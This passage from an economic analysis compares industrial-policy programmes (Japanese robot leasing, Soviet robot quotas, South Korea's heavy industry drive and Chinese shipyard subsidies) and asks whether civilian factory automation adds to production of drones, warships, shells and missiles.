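Market share also matters to a state preparing for conflict because taking it can weaken rivals. When a subsidised Chinese plant drives a foreign competitor out of business, the competitor's country loses machines and trained workers that it would need in a crisis, and it may come to depend on China for the product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* describes growing foreign dependence on Chinese supply chains. A gain in efficiency has no comparable effect on a rival. If Chinese factories learned to make the same number of gearboxes with fewer workers, China would be richer, but a German competitor might lose no orders.

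Boullenois and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that China can have slowing growth and a stronger industrial base at the same time. But inefficiency still matters to a state that cares mainly about security. Although a short war depends on the factories that exist when it starts, a rivalry that lasts for decades depends more on income, which pays for research, ships and soldiers. A country that wastes capital every year will have less income. Local governments in China already face rising costs from these policies.

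The effect on new firms could be harmful for the same reason. Ma found that the number of new businesses fell most steeply in the car, electronics and electrical industries, which a country would look to for drones and other new equipment. If that finding holds, the robot subsidies strengthened existing large producers partly at the expense of companies that might have made something different.

Spare capacity is also less useful when it depends on foreign parts. Foreign firms control about 90 percent of China's market for high-end ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into the precise straight-line movement of a cutting tool or a robot. A Chinese plant might have the capacity to build twice as many precision machine tools, but if its supply of ball screws stopped, it could build only as many as its stock allowed.

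## What happened when earlier governments tried to modernise industry by plan?

MIC2025 ended only last year, too recently for anyone to know its long-term effects, but older programmes began decades ago. Japan and the Soviet Union promoted robots in the 1980s, South Korea built up heavy industry in the 1970s, and China subsidised its shipyards from the mid-2000s. Economists have estimated the effects of the Korean and shipbuilding programmes, but the evidence on the two robot programmes consists mostly of robot counts and reports from factories.

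### Japan: robots for rent

The first robot made in Japan, in 1969, cost 12 million yen, according to its maker, Kawasaki Robotics. That was about 33 years of a university graduate's starting salary, which was then about 30,000 yen a month. Small firms still struggled to afford robots a decade later. In 1980 robot makers and insurance companies, with government backing, set up the Japan Robot Leasing Corporation to buy robots and rent them to small and medium-sized firms.

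Japan tried this with computers. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company(JECC)* describes how customers applied to JECC, which bought the machines from manufacturers and rented them out. Customers needed little money at the start, and manufacturers didn't have to finance years of rental. Public loans supplied part of JECC's funds. The American audit agency GAO (1982) noted that private banks also took loans from the Japan Development Bank, a state lender, as a signal to lend to the same industries.

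Leasing helps firms that have trouble borrowing, the group that Ma found gained least from China's robot subsidies. Suppose a workshop wants a robot that costs 5 million yen. With a 20 percent subsidy, it still has to find 4 million yen upfront. With a seven-year lease at 7 percent interest, it pays a little over 900,000 yen a year, which it may be able to cover from the wages it saves.

Japan's robot numbers rose steeply after 1980, but so did those of other countries. The table uses figures from *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987), which exclude the hand-operated manipulators and fixed-sequence machines that Japan's industry association also classed as robots.

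| Country | Robots in 1980 | Robots in 1985 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14,250 | 93,000 | 6.5 times |
| United States | 3,400 | 20,000 | 5.9 times |
| West Germany | 1,255 | 8,800 | 7.0 times |
| United Kingdom | 371 | 3,017 | 8.1 times |

Japan's robot density grew by about 57 percent a year from 1974 to 1980, then by about 43 percent a year over the next five years. If leasing had been the main cause of Japan's lead, Japan should have pulled away from the others after 1980. Tani found that a single growth rate of 47 percent a year fitted six countries well, with the United States about four years behind Japan and Britain more than seven. He thought wages were one of the most important causes. Wage differences account for about 80 percent of the variation in robot density among seven countries, but only 19 percent when the United States, which had high wages and few robots,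 is added.

National totals could hide a real effect on small firms, because large firms owned most of the robots. A companion paper, *Enterprise Size and its Impact on Penetration of Industrial Robots* (Tani, 1987), found that large and small enterprises still differed greatly in their use of robots. These figures don't show whether the gap would have been wider without leasing. Cheap finance is also little help to a firm where nobody knows how to fit a robot into the production line. Japan's industry ministry was still trying to increase small firms' use of robots in October 2025, when it set up an organisation to train advisers who help small rural firms install them, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Group to Help Rural SMEs Adopt Robots amid Labor Shortages* (2025).

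Studies of later periods give better evidence that cheaper robots lead firms to use more of them. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, found that Japanese firms eligible for a tax credit on new equipment adopted more robots. *Robots and Employment*, which covers 1978 to 2017, compares industries that faced different price trends because they used robots for different jobs, such as welding or assembly. Falling prices raised both robot use and employment. The leasing scheme probably also increased robot use, but by an unknown amount.

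### The Soviet Union: robots by quota

The Soviet government wrote robots into its plans before Japan began leasing them. Jurevich (1979), in *Industrial Robots in the USSR*, described a state programme that covered the main branches of industry and a second, due to finish by 1980, to standardise the robots' main components. In 1983 the minister of instrument making said the country had about 7,000 robots. He wanted the plants under his ministry to have at least 30,000 by the end of 1986, and the ministry gave each plant quotas for making and installing them.

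Officials counted very different machines as robots. The TUR-10 was an arm with five joints that could weld, assemble or load machine tools. The PR5-2 consisted of two to five compressed-air units that moved between fixed stops, and it could lift 320 grams. Many PR5-2s might not have counted as robots under the rules Tani applied to Japan.

Gateway to Russia's *What were the first Soviet robots like?*, a popular history article, says the Soviet Union had 6,000 robots in 1980, more than a fifth of the world's stock. If that figure and the minister's 7,000 covered the same machines, the country added only about 300 robots a year in a period when the minister described growth as very rapid. The two counts probably used different definitions, and neither is a sound basis for comparison with Japan.

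The Soviet press reported on how factories used the equipment, and some of these reports appear in JPRS's *USSR Report* (1986), a US government collection of translations. In late 1985 a Baku newspaper sent a reporter to plants that made oil equipment. One plant had a section with nine programmable machine tools, but only four were running, for one shift a day, so the section worked four of a possible 18 machine-shifts. Three machines had stood idle for more than three months for lack of spare parts, and two others were waiting for a specialist from Odessa to start them up. Another plant had to send an employee to Ryazan, some 2,000 kilometres away, for a circuit board. The planners nevertheless wanted 1,000 more such tools and 150 robot systems in the industry by 1990.

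The technology worked when someone kept it running. The Baku plant cut the time to machine one type of shaft from 18 minutes to about nine. But Soviet factory directors had strong reasons not to depend on new machines. They had to meet output targets, and stopping a line to modernise it put those targets at risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy* (1988), which summarises a study for the US Congress, reports that managers put off replacing equipment, stockpiled new machines and kept old ones as backups. NZPA-Reuter's *Robotophobia hits Russia* reports a complaint in *Pravda* that factories switched off the automatic functions of new machines and kept the same number of workers to run them by hand. A factory that did this gained nothing from the equipment it had installed as planned.

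Quotas also damaged the supply of machines. In 1985 planners told the makers of electronic control systems to raise output by 70 percent, after years of 20 to 30 percent growth. The ministry rushed five more plants into production without adequate equipment for testing quality. On one day, inspectors examined 28 of these plants' systems and passed six. A machine-building plant in Kaluga kept an old lathe next to its new one in case the new one failed.

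Journalists probably chose bad plants to make a point, so these cases don't show how the average Soviet robot performed. Cooper (1984), in *The application of industrial robots in the Soviet engineering industry*, also found that factories had many problems adopting robots and using them effectively, although he thought economic and social conditions favoured the programme in many respects. The programme seems to have failed if its purpose was higher output. Its long-run effect is harder to judge because the Soviet Union collapsed. Panin (2014) reports that Russia bought 800 of the 160,000 robots sold worldwide in the previous year, and had fewer than 10 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with a world average of 60.

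The programme also seems to have done little for Soviet military power in the short run. According to the congressional study, the government was making the defence industry help with civilian production, including robots. Soviet military leaders seem to have accepted this in the hope of better weapons later.

### South Korea: heavy industry for defence and exports

South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive began in 1973 under President Park Chung-hee. The United States had withdrawn about 20,000 soldiers two years earlier, and Park wanted South Korea to be able to make its own weapons. The country had little of the steel and machinery industry it needed to do so. The drive covered steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. State-controlled banks lent to chosen firms at low interest rates, and the government gave these firms tax breaks and expected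 them to export. The drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

The drive is unusually useful for research because it started and ended suddenly. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) assembled historical data to compare the targeted Korean industries with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries grew significantly more. They also gained what Lane calls dynamic comparative advantage, meaning that Korea became better at making their products relative to other countries. These gains lasted after the government withdrew its support.

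Lane also studied the industries that bought from the targeted ones, using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A toy maker, for example, buys a lot of plastic resin from petrochemical plants, and a sawmill buys almost none. If the drive gave Korean firms better or cheaper resin, toy makers should have grown faster than sawmills, even though the government targeted neither. Lane found that industries that relied more on targeted materials did benefit, which a study of the targeted industries alone would have missed.

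Comparisons of this kind measure relative growth. If steel output doubles while furniture output rises by 40 percent, some of the gap could exist because banks had less money left for furniture makers, so part of steel's relative gain would be furniture's loss. The Korean government could also have picked industries that were about to grow anyway. By 1980 several of the new heavy machinery plants had far more capacity than orders, and the government pushed their owners into mergers. Lane acknowledges in *Manufacturing revolutions*, his VoxDev summary of the research, that whether such policies caused East Asia's growth remains in dispute. His results support the narrower claim that the drive had a lasting effect on which industries Korea was good at.

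### China's shipyards

China built less than 10 percent of the world's ships at the turn of the century. The government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010, and provinces added their own support. New yards got cheap coastal land and quick licences, and existing ones got low-interest loans, cheap steel and export credit. China overtook Japan and South Korea as a shipbuilder in 2009.

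The Chinese government did not publish what it spent on shipbuilding. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates the spending from the behaviour of 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards between 1998 and 2014. In its model, each yard decides every quarter how much to build, how much to invest and whether to close, and investors decide whether to open new yards. The model estimates the costs that would make these decisions profitable. If Chinese yards built more after 2006 than steel prices, ship prices and their own size and experience can explain, the paper attributes the difference to subsidies. It then simulates how the industry would have developed without them.

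China's shipbuilding subsidies from 2006 to 2013 came to an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), almost half of the industry's revenue in those years. About 431 billion went to help new yards open, 156 billion to production and 37 billion to investment. The subsidies raised China's share of the world market from 29 to 42 percent, but about 70 percent of the extra output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. Those yards' profits fell by 144 billion yuan.

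For every 100 yuan of subsidy, the lifetime profits of China's shipyards rose by only 18 yuan. Cheaper ships also helped buyers, but Chinese shipowners placed less than a tenth of world orders, so including their gains raises the return only to 24 yuan. The return was low partly because the subsidies more than doubled the number of new yards, from 64 to 143, and many were small and inefficient. When orders dried up after the financial crisis, these yards still had to pay for land, managers and maintenance.

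For every 100 yuan spent, subsidies for investment alone would have returned 74 yuan, subsidies for production alone 50, and subsidies for new yards alone 32. Together they returned less than any one of them alone, because production and investment subsidies kept open the weak yards that entry subsidies had attracted. The government spent 90 percent of the money in the boom years of 2006 to 2008, when yards were already full and expansion was expensive. Production and investment subsidies would have returned 70 yuan per 100 in the slump of 2009 to 2013, against 38 in the boom.

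China stopped approving new shipyards in 2009, and in 2014 it published the first "White List" of firms with priority for support. Subsidising only the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 71 yuan for every 100 spent, compared with 37 for subsidising every yard. But only 31 of the 56 yards that officials chose were among the most profitable, and the list favoured state-owned firms. Subsidies that ended after three to five years would also have done better than permanent ones.

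The estimates depend heavily on the model, in which any omitted cause of rapid expansion looks like a subsidy. For example, if investors in 2007 overestimated how long high ship prices would last, the model would attribute some of the yards they built to government support. Entry subsidies are the largest item in the total and the most exposed to this error. An earlier study by Kalouptsidi, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) summarises, also found that government support made the Chinese industry much larger but brought small gains relative to its cost. However, that study used a similar method.

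A government could accept a low return to the shipyards if the country gained elsewhere. Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that yards learned from each other or that their costs fell with experience, and shipbuilding used less than 1.5 percent of China's steel. Trade is a better argument, because more ships meant lower freight rates. By a rough calculation, this raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, while subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. The subsidies would have paid for themselves through trade alone if China gained about 8 cents in income from each additional dollar of trade, but the economists did not estimate how much it gained.

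The military argument rests on 13 state-owned yards that build both merchant ships and warships. Their deliveries of both rose severalfold between 2006 and 2013. The economists call this evidence suggestive because the data are thin. China's naval budget was also growing, so the navy might have received many of these warships without any support for merchant shipbuilding. The yards' current capabilities are a separate question, relevant to whether civilian factories add to military production.

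### What separates the cases

Japanese and Soviet factories could both get robots, but Soviet plants had less reason to use them well. A Japanese car maker that left its robots idle would have had higher costs than its rivals, while a Soviet plant could do so without losing business, because the plan assigned its customers. In this respect Chinese factories today are much closer to Japan's. A private toy maker in Guangdong that installs a useless vision system has wasted its own money, even if the city paid for a third of it. The risk of waste is greater at the state-owned firms that are expected to adopt AI first under the AI + Manufacturing initiative, because their managers answer to the officials who set the targets.

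Idle machines in Baku lacked spare parts and people who could repair them. China has a large robot industry, so a factory there is unlikely to send someone across the country for a circuit board. Skilled workers may be harder to find. In a 2016 plan, Chinese ministries forecast that MIC2025's ten sectors would be short of almost 30 million skilled workers by 2025. Such forecasts are rough, but a small foundry that gets a model voucher needs someone who can connect the model to its furnaces, while Shanghai's vouchers pay for computing power, models and data. Japan's new advisers for rural firms address this need directly.

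Exports can test whether support is working, because foreign buyers have no reason to please a ministry. But high exports don't guarantee that subsidies are well spent. China exported more than 80 percent of its ships, yet its subsidies had a low return because weak yards kept receiving money. Barwick and colleagues cite the economist Dani Rodrik, who contrasts East Asian governments that withdrew support from firms that performed badly with Latin American governments that had no effective way to do so. The AI + Manufacturing initiative's 2027 targets include no performance test for support. A Chinese city could add one by paying half of a voucher when a factory installs its system and the rest a year later if scrap or costs have fallen.

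China's programme most resembles the Soviet one in its quotas, since both count installed machines or systems. Soviet planners set targets for factories, which had to take the robots and still meet their output plans. But China's targets mainly bind local officials, and private firms can decline to take part. China is therefore more likely to collect certificates and datasets of little value than to fill its factories with unwanted robots.

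The arrival of new robot makers, which Ma linked to city subsidies, may resemble the rush to open shipyards. If many of these firms are small copies of each other, supporting investment at the better ones would probably do more than subsidising new entrants. Short programmes were found to work best, but the 2027 deadline probably does not make this a short programme, because it is a date for meeting targets and Chinese industrial plans usually continue in the next plan.

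### How much four cases can show

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of competition, skills, export tests and quotas. The Soviet Union lacked competition, had too few technicians and set quotas, so its experience doesn't show which problem did the most harm. Japan had the opposite conditions, but it also had higher wages relative to robot prices. The history is also selective, since people study South Korea partly because it became rich and would be less likely to study a country that ran a similar drive and stayed poor.

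Comparisons within one case avoid much of this problem. The shipbuilding study compares several policies in the same industry over the same years, so its findings about new yards and timing are more useful than any comparison of the Soviet Union and Japan, though they may not apply to other industries. *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024) describes the shipbuilding programmes of Europe, Japan, South Korea and China as having had mixed success.

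China's subsidies for electric cars returned much more than its subsidies for ships. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) estimates that 209.6 billion yuan of subsidies in 2024 produced 708.9 billion yuan of gains for car makers and buyers, or 3.38 yuan per yuan spent, before subtracting the cost of the subsidies. The closest figure for ships, which counts gains to Chinese yards and shipowners, is 0.24. The two estimates use different models, so the ratio between them is unreliable, but such a large gap is hard to explain by method alone. Chinese drivers bought most of the cars, while foreign shipowners bought most of the ships, so more of the benefit from the car subsidies stayed in China.

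Factory robots resemble the cars in that Chinese firms buy them and keep the savings. Industrial AI differs from all these cases because software is cheap to copy. An unneeded shipyard costs money every month, while an unused AI agent costs almost nothing once it is built. Mistakes in China's current programme may therefore be cheaper than those in shipbuilding, but inspectors will also find it harder to spot idle systems.

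## Does civilian factory automation add to military production?

Spare civilian capacity has military value only if somebody can use it to make weapons, and how easily they can do that depends on the weapon. A workshop that assembles camera drones could supply an army within weeks, while a television factory with fifty times as many robots might be no use to a missile maker.

### A test in four steps

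A planner can test how much a weapon has in common with civilian industry in four steps:

1. Do civilian factories already make the product, or something very close to it? If so, the army can buy it and adapt it.
2. If not, could their machines make it? The factory would then need new tooling, materials and training, and the army would have to approve the result.
3. If not, do they make some of its parts? Output rises only if those parts are the scarce ones.
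4. If they share none of these, civilian industry helps only indirectly, by paying taxes or releasing workers for arms plants.

Civilian factory automation can add to the production of some components of a weapon but not others. An army could buy the body of a drone from a toy company, but not the warhead.

Robots and AI matter most at the second step, because engineers can reprogram a robot for a new product. Armed forces also require qualification, in which a supplier makes trial batches and the buyer measures them and test-fires some. Faster reprogramming doesn't shorten those tests much.

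### Small drones

Small drones made for civilians are also useful in war. The Chinese company DJI accounts for more than 70 percent of personal drone sales worldwide, and both sides of the war in Ukraine reportedly use its drones, according to *Civilian Skies, Military Ties* (Burke and Grumbach, 2026), a study by Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese firms. Many of the attack drones in that war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. They use much the same frames, motors and batteries as hobby racing drones.

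Estimates of Ukraine's drone output differ. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gave 6 to 7 million FPV drones for 2026, and in late November RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gave 8 to 9 million. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the total for all drones at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

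The defence ministry's figures count purchases, not production. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period of 2025, which is a rise of almost 270 percent, not 370. Charities also buy drones for the army, so part of the rise could come from the state taking over orders that others used to place.

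Most figures on Russian drone production come from Ukraine. bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* gives an estimate of 2 million drones in 2025, about double the year before. Ukrainian News reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. It also cites Russia's statistics agency for a 117 percent rise in drone production in the year to April. Growth at that rate would raise output from 2 million drones to about 4.3 million, so either the plan is very ambitious or the 2025 estimate left out many drones.

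China publishes no count of its military drones. Its civil fleet is at least 3.29 million, according to Burke and Grumbach. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* quotes a representative of the state arms trader Poly Technologies as saying the company had a government order for almost a million, but a single remark is weak evidence. ThePrint reports that Zhongwu UAV, which makes the larger Wing Loong military drone, has capacity for 200 medium and large drones a year.

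The United States is far behind on small drones. Zakharchenko reports that the Pentagon plans to order fewer than 200,000 by February 2027 under a $1.1 billion programme. Judson (2025) writes in *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* that the Army is also turning depots that used to make tank parts and shells into drone factories.

Automation explains little of this ranking. Ukraine is not a large user of industrial robots, yet it makes millions of drones a year. Russia staffed Alabuga, its biggest drone factory, partly by recruiting women, children and foreign workers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production*. Workers soldering by hand have been enough at the present scale. Robots could save labour, and a country that wanted 50 million drones a year might need them.

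Parts matter more than assembly. Frontelligence Insight analysts, cited by Euromaidan Press, think Russia only assembles many of the drones it claims to produce, because so many of the components are Chinese. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia depends entirely on Chinese turbojet engines, which cost $35,000 to $40,000 each, for its Geran-4 and Geran-5 long-range attack drones. China's civilian industry is thus already adding to Russia's military production. Russia is trying to reduce this dependence. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how the designers of one model replaced an imported honeycomb lining in the airframe with foam.

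Civilian suppliers don't make everything military drones need. Russia's 2026 plan also includes 7.8 million "combat units", apparently warheads, which no electronics factory makes. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) lists other features on display in China that have hardly any civilian buyers, such as radar-absorbing coatings and a 100-kilometre data link. Civilian industry contributes most in batteries, where China leads by a wide margin. A battery that stores more energy for the same weight lets both civilian and military drones fly farther or carry more.

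### Warships

A container ship is mostly a large steel box with an engine, while a destroyer of the same length is full of compartments, cables, sensors and weapons. Warships therefore fail the first step, but they partly pass the second because both kinds of ship need dry docks, cranes, steel plate and welders.

China's share of world shipbuilding output rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to more than 53 percent in 2025, while the American share was 0.11 percent in 2024 and practically zero in 2025, according to *Charting a New Course*, Funaiole's testimony to the US Congress. Politicians most often quote a comparison from a US Navy slide, which gives China about 23.25 million tons of annual capacity and the United States less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 to 1.

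That ratio describes merchant ships far better than warships. The slide uses gross tonnage, which measures a ship's enclosed volume. The largest container ships exceed 200,000 gross tons, so an American yard that finished one a year would triple the US figure without adding any warships to the fleet. Trevithick's *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* reports the Navy's explanation that the slide shows context and trends and is not a thorough study of Chinese commercial shipbuilding.

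The same slide projects that China's fleet will grow from 355 major naval ships in 2020 to 475 in 2035, a net gain of 120. The US fleet would grow from 296 to between 305 and 317, a gain of 9 to 21. By this measure China is adding warships about 6 to 13 times as fast as the United States, which is a large lead but far smaller than 232 to 1. This comparison leaves out the ships' size and capability, and how many new ships only replace old ones.

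How much of China's merchant shipbuilding capacity could build warships depends on who owns the yards. *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs 2025) sorted 307 Chinese shipyards by their military ties. The China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the state conglomerate that builds the navy's warships, owned 15 percent of the yards and made about 40 percent of commercial tonnage, though only some of its yards are known to build warships. The other 60 percent of tonnage came from yards outside the group, many of them private or foreign-owned and largely uninvolved in military work.

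Shipyards that build both merchant and naval vessels use the same buildings and docks for each. Before workers could assemble China's newest aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, they had to move a foreign customer's huge container ship out of the dry dock, according to CSIS's *The Threat of China's Shipbuilding Empire*. Merchant orders also help keep a yard busy between naval ones. More than 75 percent of the commercial tonnage from CSSC yards between 2019 and 2024 went to foreign buyers, and Funaiole thinks their payments probably help cover costs shared with the naval side.

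CSIS's *Murky Waters* states that China could convert commercial lines to naval production in wartime. Funaiole is more cautious about efficiency, because commercial and naval ships have such different requirements that building both may slow a yard down. The supply of parts could be a tighter limit. French and German companies sold China hundreds of marine engines for frigates and destroyers between 2013 and 2025. If those imports stopped and Chinese makers could not replace them, extra docks would produce hulls without engines. Converting merchant ships into the transports needed for a war across a strait would be easier.

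The United States has almost no merchant shipbuilding to convert to military production. One exception is the San Diego yard NASSCO, which based a class of naval support ships on its own oil tanker design.

### Artillery shells

To make a 155 mm shell, workers cut a steel bar, forge it into a hollow body and machine it to size, and another plant fills it with explosive. Car and machinery factories also have forges and lathes, so in principle they could make shell bodies. An American general, John Reim, told Breaking Defense (2025) that a modern plant could switch between calibres, from 60 mm mortar rounds to 155 mm shells, with "a simple software change and minor tooling changes".

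The showpiece for that idea is a plant in Mesquite, Texas, run by the defence company General Dynamics. *Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility* (U.S. Army, 2024) presented it as an example of the Army modernising an industrial base from the Second World War. The plant cost the Army $469 million. In July 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that, as of March, it had not made one shell body that met the specification, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026).

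The Army wanted to go from about 14,000 shells a month before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to 100,000 by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the results for each plant that makes shell bodies:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
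| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general called metal bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells. But the three working plants made about 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army finished as shells. A time lag may explain the difference, or filling may have been the slower step that month. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, so the supply of bodies will probably limit production after that.

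Mesquite failed because General Dynamics, to save time, bought equipment for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the slightly longer and heavier M795, a problem that had little to do with robots. Army officials knew the process was unproven and accepted the risk because the machines were available. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that the company will spend $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment, which came from the Turkish firm Repkon. The Army has cut its plan for the site to two lines and 20,000 shell bodies a month, and hopes other suppliers can make another 9,000 by December 2028.

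The failure still suggests that car plants could not switch to making shells quickly. General Dynamics had 20 years of experience with 155 mm shell bodies, and its machines already made a very similar shell, but after 40 months it had nothing to deliver. A civilian forge would start with less experience, although it might have a simpler machine.

Modernising existing plants worked better. The U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* credits new buildings and equipment and better automation at established plants with helping to double the production rate early in the war. It gives no separate figure for automation, which may have mattered less than the extra floor space.

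Russia makes far more shells than the United States. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimates Russia's 2025 output at about 7 million rounds of all kinds, including 3.4 million howitzer shells, or about 283,000 a month. That is nearly eight times the American figure, though the Russian total includes other calibres and the comparison leaves out production by America's European allies. An older Russian 152 mm shell costs the state under 100,000 roubles (about €1,050), several times less than a Western 155 mm shell.

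### Missiles and combat aircraft

Guided missiles share only some of their parts with civilian products. A seeker contains chips and circuit boards, and a phone factory could make similar boards, but it could not make the rocket motor. Workers mix the solid propellant, pour it into a casing, let it cure and X-ray it for cracks, because a cracked motor can explode. Hardly any civilian product needs a solid rocket motor. The US Defense Department reported in 2022 that the number of American makers of these motors had fallen from six to two since the 1990s.

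Explosives also come from only a few plants. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and the Army ordered a new plant only in 2024. The propellant and charges for American shells come mostly from two sites, in Virginia and Tennessee. Skilled labour is also scarce, as the effort to restart Stinger production showed.

Missile production is therefore growing slowly. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, in 2025, and agreed in January 2026 to raise yearly output to about 2,000 over seven years. The Army wants 19,002 guided artillery rockets a year, with deliveries at that rate starting in 2030, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Targets Dramatic Rise In GMLRS Production*. Russia made an estimated 2,500 missiles in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews, and China does not publish a total.

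More money doesn't always bring more weapons, even without a motor shortage. Peck (2026) reports in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* that the contractor for one advanced tank round delivered 1.5 percent of the rounds it was due to supply between 2021 and 2026. In *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (2026), Peck writes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in November that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need. A company that can't predict its orders has little reason to automate.

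Some civilian factories use the same kinds of machine tools that cut parts for combat aircraft. Blaugher and colleagues note that Foxconn and Fanuc adapted aerospace tools to mass-produce the metal frames of iPhones. In principle, the same tools could go back to cutting aluminium brackets for fighters. But a fighter also needs radar, software and turbine blades that survive extreme heat. China missed its Made in China 2025 targets for civil aviation, which needs some of the same skills. China's fighter output is a state secret, so outsiders can't check whether better civilian machining has raised it.

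### Robots and AI inside arms plants and shipyards

Announcements about AI in military production are much easier to find than evidence of results. In December 2025 the US Navy announced $448 million for Ship OS, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to plan work at shipyards and their suppliers. The Navy said the system cut a scheduling task at the submarine builder Electric Boat from 160 hours to under ten minutes. Faster scheduling will speed up submarine deliveries only if welders were waiting for the plans, and a shortage of welders looks like the larger problem. Carlos Del Toro, then Navy secretary, said in February 2023 that with unemployment under 4 percent, it was hard to find workers for a shipyard.

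The evidence from China consists of plans, such as the AI + Manufacturing initiative's guidance for shipyards, and lists of model firms. Nobody has published how many more hulls or aircraft parts those firms make because of automation.

South Korean shipbuilding provides indirect evidence on this question. Funaiole describes the country's leading shipyards as extremely efficient, with automated systems and highly trained workers. Yet South Korea and Japan's combined share of world shipbuilding output fell from 58 to 38 percent in a decade, as Chinese yards benefited from discounted steel and cheap loans. Automation may have kept the Korean yards in business, but it did not make up for the difference in state support.

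### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of removing the barriers between its civilian economy and its armed forces, so that each can use the other's technology, factories and people. In theory, it could bring the results of civilian automation into arms production, for example by letting a private robot maker equip a missile plant or a navy yard adopt a merchant yard's building methods. The chief engineer of the Jiangnan shipyard has publicly urged the industry to use merchant building methods in navy yards.

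The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) called military-civil fusion "primarily aspirational" because state-owned firms still dominated the defence sector and few private companies took part. Those that tried found military purchasing rules as burdensome as American firms find theirs. More recently, the online defence journal War on the Rocks has credited closer ties between universities, private firms and research institutes with progress on hypersonic weapons and drone swarms, but says structural problems in military purchasing remain.

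*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, about four in five of which won only one. State-owned firms and research institutes with long-standing military ties still lead among the 338 that won more than one. The contracts cover AI for any military purpose, so they are not evidence of whether arms plants produce more.

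Drones are the policy's clearest success. China accounted for more than a quarter of world military drone sales from 2018 to mid-2024, while most of its other arms exports stagnated, according to Defense One (2025). Burke and Grumbach studied firms that first exhibited at Shenzhen's civilian drone fair in 2024 and returned in 2026. On average, these firms won 2.8 defence contracts in the three years before their first appearance (about 0.9 a year) and 4.5 in the two years after (about 2.3 a year).

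According to the study, contacts at the fair may have helped. But it had no comparison group of firms that stayed away, and the Chinese military was probably buying more drones from all suppliers in those years. Firms that had failed by 2026 also dropped out of the sample. A better-supported finding is that at least 24 percent of the 2026 exhibitors in Datenna's records have provable defence ties, although a single contract counts as a tie.

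Military-civil fusion seems to work best where civilian and military production were already closely related. CSSC already owned both merchant and naval yards, and a camera drone is similar to a military one. It is harder to get private civilian firms, such as a car-parts maker in Zhejiang, to qualify as missile suppliers, and there is much less evidence that China has managed this on a large scale.

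### Long wars and short wars

People who see an automated industrial base as a military asset are usually thinking of a long war. The war in Ukraine supports their view. Since it began, the United States has used more than 3.6 million 155 mm shells from its stocks for donations, sales and training, according to the inspector general. Replacing them would take more than eight years at the March 2026 production rate of 36,000 a month, or three years at 100,000 a month. CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* argues that China's shipyards would give it a strategic advantage in a longer war, and Funaiole adds that the yards could repair damaged warships as well as replace lost ones.

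The opposing view is that forces and stockpiles on the first day decide short wars, and that new production arrives too late. A small calculation shows when each view is right. Suppose one country starts with 1,000 missiles and makes 50 a month, while its rival starts with 600 and makes 150. After *t* months they have had this many in total:

first country: 1,000 + 50*t*

rival: 600 + 150*t*

The bigger stockpile counts for more until the totals become equal after four months, and the bigger factory counts for more from then on. If the rival has to convert civilian plants first and makes only 50 a month for the first year, the totals become equal after 16 months instead. Each month of conversion delays that point by a month, so the speed of conversion matters as much as the size of the industry.

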